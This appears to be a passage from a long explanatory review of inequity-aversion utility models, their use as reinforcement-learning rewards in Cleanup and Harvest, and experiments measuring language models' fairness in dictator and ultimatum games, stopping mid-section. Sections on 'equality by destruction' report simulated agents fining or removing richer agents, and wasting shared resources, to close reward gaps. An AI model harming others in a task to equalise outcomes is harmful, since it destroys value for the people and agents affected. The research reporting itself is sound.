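To represent these ideals, Cappelen and colleagues replaced the comparison with the other player's payoff by a comparison with one's own fair share. In a slightly simplified notation, the utility function is

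*U* = *y* − *k* × (*y* − *m*)² / (2*X*),

where *X* is the total, *y* is the amount a person keeps, *m* is the amount they consider their fair share, and *k* measures how much they care about fairness. The person does best by keeping *m* + *X*/*k*, or the whole total if that is smaller.

Suppose player 1 invests 200 at the high rate, producing 800, and player 2 invests 100 at the low rate, producing 200. Player 1 has made two thirds of the total investment and produced 80% of the total income of 1,000. The table shows what each player would give the other if chosen as dictator, assuming *k* = 5.

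| Ideal | Player 1's fair share | Player 1 gives | Player 2's fair share | Player 2 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 133 | 333 | 467 |
| Libertarian | 800 | 0 | 200 | 600 |

All six dictators care equally about fairness, but the libertarian in player 1's position gives nothing and would look selfish to an observer. The average gift across the two positions is 300 in every row, so researchers can't tell from the average which ideal people hold. They have to look at how gifts change with investments and rates.

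Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% were liberal egalitarians and 18.4% were libertarians. The standard errors are between 7 and 9 percentage points, so it is uncertain which of the first two groups is larger. But leaving out any one of the three ideals made the model fit much worse. The students also differed greatly in how much they cared about fairness. About 35% cared so little that their most likely choice was to give nothing, 30% compromised, and 35% mostly followed their ideal.

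The estimates describe the group and can't be used to classify individuals. Of the 96 students, 75 gave less than any of the three ideals required, so their choices alone don't show which ideal they held.

The study found little sign of the self-deception that Konow reported. If students had chosen whichever ideal favoured them in each pairing, they could have justified taking 59% on average when the partners differed in investment or rate, and 50% when they did not. They took 73% and 71% respectively, a difference that may be due to chance. Konow's dictators all had the higher rate, which gave them a ready excuse and may explain why more of them changed their view of what was fair.

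The same formula can account for the exam experiment. For someone with *k* = 4 who thinks money belongs to whoever earned it, the best gift is 25% of unearned money, nothing from their own earnings and 75% of the recipient's earnings. In the experiment, dictators gave an average of 20% of unearned money and nothing from their own earnings, and the most common gift from a recipient's $40 was 75%. A single value of *k* therefore produces all three patterns, although it was picked to match the last one.

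#### Adapting the Fehr–Schmidt function

Fehr and Charness suggest a version with straight lines, which is closer to the Fehr–Schmidt function:

*U* = *y* − α′ × max(*m* − *y*, 0) − β′ × max(*y* − *m*, 0).

A dictator whose utility function measures inequity against the fair share keeps that share if β′ is above 1 and everything if β′ is below 1. In the ordinary function, the threshold for β is 0.5, because each unit given away narrows the gap to the other player by two units but the gap to the fair share by one. A modeller who takes α and β from published estimates must double them to use them in this version.

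The modeller must also decide whether to count money that is not in the pot. In the example, suppose each player started with 300 and kept what they did not invest, so player 1 has 100 left and player 2 has 200. A strict egalitarian who splits the pot equally leaves them with 600 and 700. Someone who wants to equalise everything they take home gives 550 from the pot to player 1 and 450 to player 2, so that both end with 650. An inequity-averse person who counts investment costs therefore gives more of the pot to the player who invested more, without any notion of merit.

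### How views of merit vary

The proportion of people who hold each of the three ideals differs between populations. A later study of Norwegian and German students by Cappelen and others, which Fehr and Charness cite, found that 22.5% were strict egalitarians, 42.5% liberal egalitarians and 35% libertarians.

Differences between countries are much larger. Almås and others had about 65,800 people in 60 countries decide whether to redistribute money between two workers, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing. In one version, a lottery had decided who got the money, and in another, the more productive worker had earned it. On average, the inequality people left in place, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 26 percentage points higher when it reflected productivity. In India and China, the source of the inequality made almost no difference, because people accepted a great deal of inequality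 even when it came from a lottery. Nearly 75% of people in those two countries had libertarian views, compared with 10–15% in Canada, Australia and Norway, where close to half rewarded merit but not luck. Strict egalitarians made up roughly 20–30% in most countries.

These people had no money at stake, so the study could not show who would act on their ideal at their own expense. Fehr and Charness report that people who behave selfishly with unearned money are just as selfish when somebody has earned it. Among inequity-averse people, 60% gave more to a better performer and 40% always split equally.

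Students in the United States may also be unusual in respecting what others have earned. In an experiment by Jakiela, dictators could take money that recipients had either won by rolling a die or earned by working. American students treated the two cases very differently, whereas villagers in rural Kenya left no more to recipients who had earned the money, and if anything slightly less.

Even people who reward merit usually judge it by results. Several experiments, including one by Andre, gave participants credible information that a disadvantaged worker would have performed much better with equal opportunities. Most participants ignored this and rewarded actual performance. A simulated agent that corrected for unequal opportunities might be fairer than most people, but would model their behaviour less accurately.

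### Whom people compare themselves with

In an experiment with four players, it is reasonable to assume that each player compares themselves with all the others. An employee in a large firm might look at every colleague, the average wage, or only the person at the next desk. If an employee earns 30 and four colleagues earn 10, 30, 30 and 70, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 the penalty depends heavily on which comparison the employee makes.

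| Comparison | Gap | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four colleagues | average shortfall 10, average lead 5 | 6.25 | 23.75 |
| The colleagues' average wage (35) | 5 behind | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| The highest earner (70) | 40 behind | 20 | 10 |
| A colleague with the same wage (30) | none | 0 | 30 |

The choice of comparison also affects what the employee would do. Suppose they could give up 3 to reduce the highest earner's wage by 10. An employee who looks only at the highest earner would accept, because their score rises from 10 to 10.5. An employee who compares themselves with each colleague would refuse, because their score falls from 23.75 to 21.06. An employee who compares themselves with the average wage would also refuse, because their score falls from 27.5 to 24.25.

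The difference grows in a larger firm. If 95 more colleagues earned 30, the highest earner would add only about 0.2 to the penalty of someone who compares themselves with everybody, but still 20 to the penalty of someone who compares themselves only with that earner.

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, writes the Fehr–Schmidt function with a separate α and β for every other person. A modeller can then set both to zero for people who don't matter to the agent and give a close colleague more weight than a stranger. But the number of parameters grows with the size of the group, and ordinary experiments provide no estimates for them.

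Studies of real wages show that comparisons matter, but do not establish whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of roughly 10,000 people in Britain, in which Clark and Oswald estimated each person's expected wage from their socioeconomic characteristics. Other things being equal, people with higher expected wages were less satisfied with their jobs. This suggests that people compare themselves with others like them, but Clark and Oswald defined the comparison group themselves, and job satisfaction does not measure willingness to give up money. Studies by Agell and Lundborg and by Bewley found that relative pay limits how firms can set wages internally, which suggests that co-workers are another comparison group.

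People may also compare their pay with what they had expected. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe advertised a job with a "projected" wage of €15 an hour, then paid some workers €10, some €15 and some €20. Workers paid €10 produced 21% less than those paid €15, and the difference lasted. Workers paid €20 produced about as much as those paid €15.

A reference point of €15 with a larger α than β would fit this pattern, though workers may also have been punishing an employer they considered unfair. Comparing wages with the employer's income would explain it less well, because a worker on €20 an hour is probably still poorer than the employer. In the laboratory, a high wage can put the worker ahead of the employer. Fehr and Charness think the different role of inequality aversion in the two settings may be an important reason why high wages raise effort more reliably in the laboratory than in real jobs.

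### Equal chances or equal results

Some prizes can't be divided. Saito describes two brothers who love football, one of whom finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He could secretly keep it or propose a coin flip to decide who goes. The coin flip gives both brothers the same chance but always leaves one without a ticket.

Suppose the ticket is worth 1 and the brother who found it has α = 1 and β = 0.6. Keeping the ticket gives him a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and giving it away gives him −1. If he applies the Fehr–Schmidt function to the final payoffs, the coin flip is worth the average of the two, −0.3, so he keeps the ticket.

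This result holds for every α and β. The coin flip's score is the average of the scores for keeping the ticket and giving it away, so it always lies between them. Anyone who would rather keep the ticket than give it away would therefore also rather keep it than flip a coin. The fairness of the coin flip does not enter the calculation.

One could apply the function to expected payoffs instead. Each brother expects half a ticket from the coin flip, so there is no inequality and the score is 0.5, which is better than 0.4. But this version ignores inequality in the actual results. A coin flip that gives both brothers a ticket or neither would score the same as one that gives exactly one of them a ticket, since each brother expects half a ticket either way.

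Saito combines the two:

*V* = δ × (score of the expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (expected score of the final payoffs).

Here δ, which is unrelated to Charness and Rabin's δ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a person cares about equal chances compared with equal results. For the brother with the ticket, the coin flip is worth 0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ), which is at least 0.4 if δ is at least 0.875. In general, when α is larger than β, a person flips the coin if

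δ ≥ (1 + α − β) / (α + β).

With α = 4 and β = 0.6, δ must be at least 0.96. If β is below 0.5, δ would have to be above 1, so the person never flips the coin. Saito's formula therefore predicts that people share their chances only if they would give away half in an ordinary dictator game and care far more about equal chances than about equal results.

In dictator games with a prize that cannot be divided, some people share the chance of winning it. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni gave 60 people a choice between taking €1, donating it to the Red Cross, and letting chance decide with equal probability. A quarter left it to chance. If the Fehr–Schmidt function is applied to final payoffs, only someone exactly indifferent between keeping and donating the money would make that choice. Saito cites three other studies in which a considerable number of dictators gave the recipient an equal chance of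 winning.

This shows that something is missing from the usual calculation, but it is weak support for Saito's particular formula. Saito did not estimate δ, and the Red Cross is not really someone people compare their income with. δ could be measured directly with a lottery in which a person gets nothing and the other player gains or loses 1 with equal probability. The experimenter would find the payoff *c* that, if given to both players, the person considers exactly as good as the lottery. Then δ = 1 + 2*c*/(α + β). With α = 1, β = 0.6 and *c* = −0.2, for example, δ is 0.75, and the person would keep the ticket.

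An agent with a high δ also needs a rule for what to do after the coin lands. If the brother loses and scores his options again, keeping the ticket is still worth 0.4 and handing it over −1, so he would break the agreement. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues studied the division of lottery tickets between two equally deserving households and report strong support for the view that people judge such divisions by more than the final result, and do so consistently over time. To represent this, a simulated agent would have to choose a whole plan before the draw and carry it out without recalculating its score once the winner is known.

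## Using the formula as the reward of a learning agent

A simulated agent can learn from the formula through reinforcement learning. The agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes an action more likely if more reward followed it than the agent had expected. The goal is to maximise the total of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

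In the simplest case, the reward is the agent's own payoff, such as 1 for each apple it eats. To make the agent inequity-averse, a programmer trains it on the Fehr–Schmidt score instead. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) did this with groups of five agents in simulated worlds where the agents can exhaust or neglect a shared resource. Later work builds on this method.

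### Rewards that arrive at different moments

A learning agent gets a reward at every step, and comparing rewards step by step penalizes taking turns. Suppose agent A eats an apple worth 1 at step 1 and agent B eats one at step 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, each agent's total is −0.1, which is lower than the 0 each would get if nobody ate.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare a running record of each agent's recent rewards:

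*e*ᵢ now = *d* × (*e*ᵢ one step ago) + *r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at the current step and *d* is a decay rate between 0 and 1. (They write *d* as γλ, the discount factor times a second parameter.) The modified reward is

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0).

The formula uses the records only for the comparisons and leaves the agent's own reward unchanged. The last term of the formula in the 2018 paper has a misprint, with *e*ⱼ where *e*ᵢ belongs.

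With *d* = 0.9, the turn-taking example works out as follows. Each cell gives the value for A and then for B.

| Step | Rewards | Scores without smoothing | Records | Scores with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.4, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.4, −0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 1 | −0.05, 0.94 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9 | −0.045, −0.054 |
| Total | 1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 | | 0.305, 0.386 |

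Taking turns now scores better than not eating. Smoothing reduces the gap at step 2 from 1 to 0.1, but it doesn't help at step 1, because the records don't yet include the apple that B is about to eat.

Smoothing also makes the total penalty for a lasting lead much larger. If A eats one apple and B never eats, A's lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, and A is penalised at every step. The leads add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so with β = 0.6 the penalties for one apple total 6, ignoring discounting. This agent would learn to stop eating, whereas a person with the same β splits the money in a dictator game. A modeller who takes α and β from human experiments should therefore multiply them by about 1 − *d* before using them here, though this correction is accurate only for gaps that nobody closes.

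Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the decay rate is 0.9, these correspond to α = 50 and β = 0.5 in a one-off game. That β is in the human range, but that α is about a hundred times the human average.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. At each step, waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river until it covers 40% of the water, at which point no apples grow. Every episode, or round of play, starts with the river too dirty, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and agents who stay in the field eat the apples that the cleaners make possible, so Cleanup is a public goods game played over time.

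In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The chance of regrowth at an empty spot is 0.5% per step with one apple nearby, 2% with two and 5% with three or more. In both worlds, an agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

Agents trained only on their own rewards failed in both worlds. In Cleanup, groups averse to being ahead did much better. Two of the five agents cleaned consistently, and the group earned a large total. But nearly everyone had to be averse to being ahead, because agents without this aversion exploited those who had it. Aversion to being behind did not help, since fining a free rider does not make cleaning more rewarding.

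Harvest gave the opposite result. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little, but a single agent averse to being behind could protect the apples by fining those who ate too many. This matches the theory of the public goods game, where one selfish player can end voluntary cooperation but a single player willing to punish can be enough to enforce contributions.

The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality. Overeating brings a reward now and a loss much later, and a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two. An immediate penalty gives the agent a signal to stop overeating before the loss arrives.

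Hughes and colleagues also give a simplified argument for why aversion to being ahead works in Cleanup. If a fraction *s* of a large group cooperates, a defector's average lead is *s* times the advantage of defecting. The penalty cancels that advantage only if β × *s* is at least 1, which requires a β above 1. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such values, but smoothing allows them in effect by penalising the agent many times for the same lead. With two cooperators out of five, β has to be at least 2.5, and a β of 0.05 has that total effect if the decay rate is 0.98.

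### Later tests and a correction

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) keeps the smoothing but replaces α and β with a target for how rewards should be divided. It expresses the division as an angle, which is 0° if the agent has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others have everything. Any distance from the target reduces the agent's reward. In Cleanup, groups aiming for 45° earned an average of 1.1 per episode, groups aiming for 90° earned 564, and mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939. Differences between agents therefore affect how much a group earns, as they do in the models of human play.

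In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retrained the 2018 inequity-averse agent with a newer learning algorithm, using five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| What the agents learn from | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 248 | 5 | 211 |
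| Own rewards plus a bonus for others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Inequity aversion as in 2018 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and a forecast | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

The altruistic agents in the second row produced the most in Cleanup, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents produced less but shared it more equally. They did very badly in Harvest, where they either almost stopped eating or fired at one another. The Harvest average is very imprecise because the runs differed widely.

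Mohamed and colleagues think the records hold back the 2018 agent in Cleanup. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing lately, so it looks far behind, although apples are about to grow for it. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, the others stop eating. Mohamed and colleagues added a forecast of what each agent is about to earn, which roughly doubled the output of their inequity-averse agents. With it, every agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

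The records also restart with each episode, so they cannot represent turn-taking across episodes. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 to open a door, and the two agents at the door then earn 10 each. Inequity-averse agents reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three took the loss every time. When Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of average earnings across episodes, the poorest agent went from losing 1 to gaining 1.27 per episode. The total fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on who should take the loss next.

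### Combining altruism and fairness

Another approach counts only future rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) applies the CES function, which combines altruism with a preference for even splits, to each agent's discounted future rewards. The paper carries the heading of a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026, and it compares the method only with approaches from 2018 or earlier. In the turn-taking example, with a discount factor of 0.9, A's future rewards at step 1 are 1 and B's are 0.9, so the two look almost equal. At step 2, however, A's future rewards are 0 and B's are 1, so A looks worse off because the reward it has already eaten is not counted. Records of past rewards cause a similar error for an agent that is about to eat.

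The CES function raises each payoff to a power *c*, and this fails for negative rewards such as fines. With *c* = 0.5, a fine of 50 would require the square root of −50. Wei and colleagues therefore apply the function to gains and losses separately and subtract one result from the other:

*U* = CES(gains) − CES(losses),

where losses enter as positive numbers. If the agent gains 10 and the other loses 4, with a weight of 0.3 on its own payoff and *c* = 0.5, the gains score 0.9 and the losses 1.96, so *U* = −1.06.

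This makes the formula computable but reverses its preference for equal outcomes when agents lose. With equal weights and *c* = 0.5, a loss of 4 for each agent scores −4, while a loss of 8 for one and nothing for the other scores −2, so the agent would rather put the whole loss on one of them. The reversal probably had little effect on the results, because fines are the only losses in these worlds and all the agents soon learned not to fine each other.

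Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents. They ran each method ten times in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail.

| Method | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Reward per step, both agents together |
|---|---|---|
| CES reward | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Group average as reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion (2018) | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

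In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the CES reward and in three with inequity aversion. In Harvest, the CES agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the group average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so it is much weaker evidence.

Changing the parameters showed the separate effects of the two motives. More weight on the other agent increased the amount of cleaning, and a lower *c* divided the work and the rewards more evenly without increasing the total. The agents tended not to punish free riders, as expected, because the function never rewards hurting anyone.

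### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

The 2018 method gives every agent the records of all the others at every step. People don't have this information, and neither would a robot dealing with another company's robot. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then use the same predictor on what it observes happening to others. If an agent predicts a reward of 1 for itself from an apple, it also predicts a reward of 1 for any other agent that gets one.

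The estimates were accurate even when agents saw only the area around them, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher between estimated and true rewards in Cleanup. The forecast worked poorly. With a limited view, inequity-averse agents that used it earned no reward in Cleanup, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards also reduced their reward to zero.

The method also assumes that everyone values things the same way. When two of five agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1, they ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. Even agents that knew the true values did not correct for this difference.

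### When agents earn on different scales

In *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), ten agents played Harvest. Five received a reward of 0.5 per apple, and the other five received 1.5. Suppose one agent of each kind eats an apple at every step. With a decay rate of 0.9, their reward records approach 5 and 15. At α = 0.5, the poorer agent's penalty is then 5 per step, ten times its reward for an apple. In the experiment, the agents with the lower reward stopped moving, and the others took all the remaining apples.

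Demir and colleagues scaled each agent's record from the lowest to the highest value it had reached so far. Both kinds of agent then collected apples, fired at each other less and left more apples to regrow. The scaling changes the reference point from equal earnings to equal success relative to one's own range, so an agent can earn three times as much as another without counting as ahead. The experiments did not examine a weakness in this scaling. Because the range comes from the agent's own history, an agent that has never had more than one apple reaches the top of its scale with a single apple and looks as successful as one that has eaten hundreds.

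Demir and colleagues also let agents share their records only with agents they could see, which then passed the information on. They matched agents that had full information.

### Equality by destruction

An agent that is behind can close the gap by earning more or by making the others earn less. Hughes and colleagues showed the second in a small game with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected, but it gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents didn't press the button, while agents averse to being behind did. Charness and Rabin's experiments showed that people rarely do this to someone who has done nothing wrong.

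The same motive can waste much of what cooperation produces. In the original Harvest experiment, the agents that protected the apples lost huge amounts to fines. In the experiment by Demir and colleagues, low earners with an equal-division target like that of McKee and colleagues fired specifically at high earners, because removing them for 25 steps narrowed the gap. When agents are only a few apples apart, a fine of 50 also leaves the fined agent far behind everyone else. If that agent is averse to being behind, it then has a reason to fire back, which may explain the collapse in the 2026 test.

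A programmer can limit the damage by lowering α, making fines smaller, or counting the α term only against agents that have overeaten or refused to clean. The last option is closest to human behaviour, since people refuse unequal offers much more often when the other person chose the offer, but the programmer must define misbehaviour for each world.

### Parameters tuned for cooperation

Most of these papers choose the parameters that make the group earn the most. The resulting values bear little relation to human preferences and differ widely between papers. Hughes and colleagues settled on α = 5. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the same formula for Cleanup with three and with seven agents and got α = 0 and β = 0.03 both times, so these agents did not mind being behind. Wei and colleagues chose a weight of 0.3 on the agent's own payoff, so the other's payoff counts for more than its own. McKee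 and colleagues set the strength of their penalty by testing which value gave altruistic groups the highest total.

Judging the agents by their group total is reasonable if the aim is a group that cooperates. If the aim is agents that treat others as people do, a high total is not evidence of success, because real groups often fail in social dilemmas. It is more useful to compare the agents' choices with those of people in the same world.

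Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used human data to set a guilt penalty for their agents. In an existing experiment, 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when their own choice had caused it, and used that number, 1.118, as the penalty on each unit of the partner's shortfall. Their agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for people. With a penalty of 1 the figure was 39.8%, and with no penalty it was 10.1%.

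The match is probably a coincidence. The standard error of the 1.118 is 7.39, so the data are compatible with both large negative and large positive values. The number is also in points on a happiness scale, and the method does not convert these into units of payoff. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. They treat 1.118 as a starting estimate and acknowledge that it is not statistically significant. Fitting the penalty directly to people's choices between the safe payoff and the gamble would avoid the problem with units.

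Agents can also compare their contributions, which people can see. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) models human players as learning agents and smooths each agent's contributions to the public good instead of its rewards. An agent loses reward mainly when it contributes less than the group average, and to a lesser extent when others take advantage of its efforts. The strength of these motives varies between agents to represent differences between people.

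## Measuring the preferences that language models already show

The learning agents in those experiments began with no attitude to anyone else's rewards, so any such attitude came from the formula. A language model, which is a program that continues a text with plausible words, does not start from a blank state. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, including stories of generosity and revenge and papers about the ultimatum game. They then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that sound considerate.

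A model that plays a simulated person therefore already tends towards fairness or selfishness before anyone tells it how fair-minded to be. Suppose a modeller tells it to act like someone with a β of 0.25, who would give nothing in a dictator game, and it gives half. To tell whether the instruction had any effect, the modeller needs to know how much the model gives without it.

### Dividing money as a dictator

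In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged in size from Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion weights, to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion. The researchers left out GPT and Claude because others could not rerun those models themselves.

In their dictator game, the dictator keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses the offer, so a selfish dictator offers nothing. Each model answered 120 prompts in three forms. The first addressed the model directly, with a pot to divide "between us". The second described Player A and Player B and gave the model the role of Player A. The third was a request to help Player A, described as wanting as many points as possible.

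The table gives the approximate share offered when the prompt asked for a number without an explanation. The last two columns give the estimated parameters, using Fehr and Schmidt's labels. Cook and colleagues use α for being ahead and β for being behind, and report the logarithms of both parameters.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing "between us" | α (behind) | β (ahead) |
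|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
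| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Most models offered close to half when they played as Player A, while people give between 20% and 28% on average. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

The advising column is harder to interpret. Low offers there follow from the instruction to earn as many points as possible, but OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended giving away about half, which gains Player A nothing. They may have misread the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", but acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, not in this one. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and its explanation also relied on the other player accepting a small amount. The unusual refusal rule makes this dictator game look like an ultimatum game, so some of these offers may have little to do with a dislike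 of being ahead.

#### What the estimates can support

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could fit except Maverick is more averse to inequality than people typically are. Nunnari and Pozzi estimate the human averages at 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β, so the gap looks very large. All but one of the fitted β values are above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out.

The method cannot establish these values, however. Cook and colleagues use the logit formula, with λ for noise, and measure everything as a share of the pot. Below an even split, a larger offer raises the score at a rate of 2β − 1. Above it, a larger offer lowers the score at a rate of 1 + 2α. The probability of each offer therefore depends only on

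(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ.

Dictator choices determine only two quantities, but the model has three unknowns. For Mistral v0.3, the published values are α = 1.66, β = 1.81 and λ = 0.34. The values α = 0.14, β = 0.89 and λ = 0.1 give each offer the same probability as the published values do, so no number of dictator choices could distinguish the two sets.

The published estimates still support part of the conclusion. If α is not negative, they imply a β of at least 0.7 for each of the eight models that favoured an even split, whatever the noise. They also imply a β below 0.5 for Maverick, and Gemma 3's constant offers of zero suggest the same for that model. But α could be anywhere from zero upwards, so a modeller should not copy the α column into a simulation.

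### Rewording the task, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues then tried three ways of making the models more self-interested. One was to present the game as a different story with the same payoffs. In one story, a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in this story. In two stories about a rent reduction, OLMo 2 offered 22% and 6%, and Phi 4 offered 16% and 6%. But Phi 4 gave 53% when the story was about selling leftover yen to an acquaintance.

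Cook and colleagues think the stories work partly by steering models away from what they have read about these games. But the stories also change the situation, because the trader owns the money and faces an institution. In the experiment by Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, dictators who had earned their money gave hardly any of it away. People might therefore also drop to zero in these stories, and we can only find out by giving them the same prompts.

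Another method was the persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person to act as. Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a synthetic data set built to resemble the US population and collected roughly 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models. Gemma 3's offers rose above zero, though they often stayed below those of other models. Most of the other models changed their justification instead of their offer. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered 45% when playing an accountant and justified the offer in professional terms. A population simulated this way with most of these models would therefore show little variation in offers.

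Control vectors change a model's answers by altering its internal numbers. To make one, the researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". They run both prompts through the model, record the internal numbers at each step, and take the difference. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model runs shifts its answers in opposite directions.

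Steering with the vector moved offers towards zero or towards half in the four models for which Cook and colleagues show results. Even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split at extreme strengths. The vector came from prompts that used the currency-trading story but also worked in the plain dictator game, so it probably captures something more general than one scenario. The same tools worked less reliably in a job-search task with many steps, where the models' choices were also less consistent.

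### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

A model's answers in the ultimatum game can also reveal α. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Each model proposed either for itself or on behalf of a human user, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share the model would accept.

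The last column of the table applies the threshold formula to the average smallest share.

| Model | Average offer | Average smallest share accepted | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

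The two smallest models have very high values of α. The other four have values of 0.25 or less, well under the human average of 0.83 in strategic games, so they would accept less fair offers than people do.

#### Who the opponent is

Individual models' offers varied more than the averages suggest. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 7% when it advised a person playing against an AI. DeepSeek's model offered people about half at every stake, but its offer to another AI fell from about 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. A selfish proposer might do this if it expected people to refuse low offers and AIs to accept them when the sum is large. Gemma 3, by contrast, offered half of $10 to an AI and 11% to a person.

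Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the offered share by 5 to 13 percentage points in four models, raised it by 6 points in Gemma 3 and did not change it in GPT-5 mini. The stake had a much smaller effect on people's offers in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues than on most of these models' offers.

#### Offers above half

The Fehr–Schmidt function never predicts an offer above half, yet the two smallest models offered more than 60% on average. Araujo and Uhlig first suspected that training on human ratings had made the models too accommodating. In a revised version of the paper, they conclude that these offers reflect the risk of refusal. In one answer, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would accept.

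This is poor strategy, because no model demanded more than half on average, and even Mistral asked for 47%. But it means that a generous offer is weak evidence about β. Araujo and Uhlig note that the models' explanations are also weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible reason for a number it produced in some other way.

GPT-5 mini erred in the other direction, offering people about 18% when it played for itself. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration, 70% of responders refuse anything below a quarter, so most of these offers would fail.

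#### Larger sums and newer models

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reused the instructions from an experiment in Indian villages, where stakes ran from 20 to 20,000, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times per condition.

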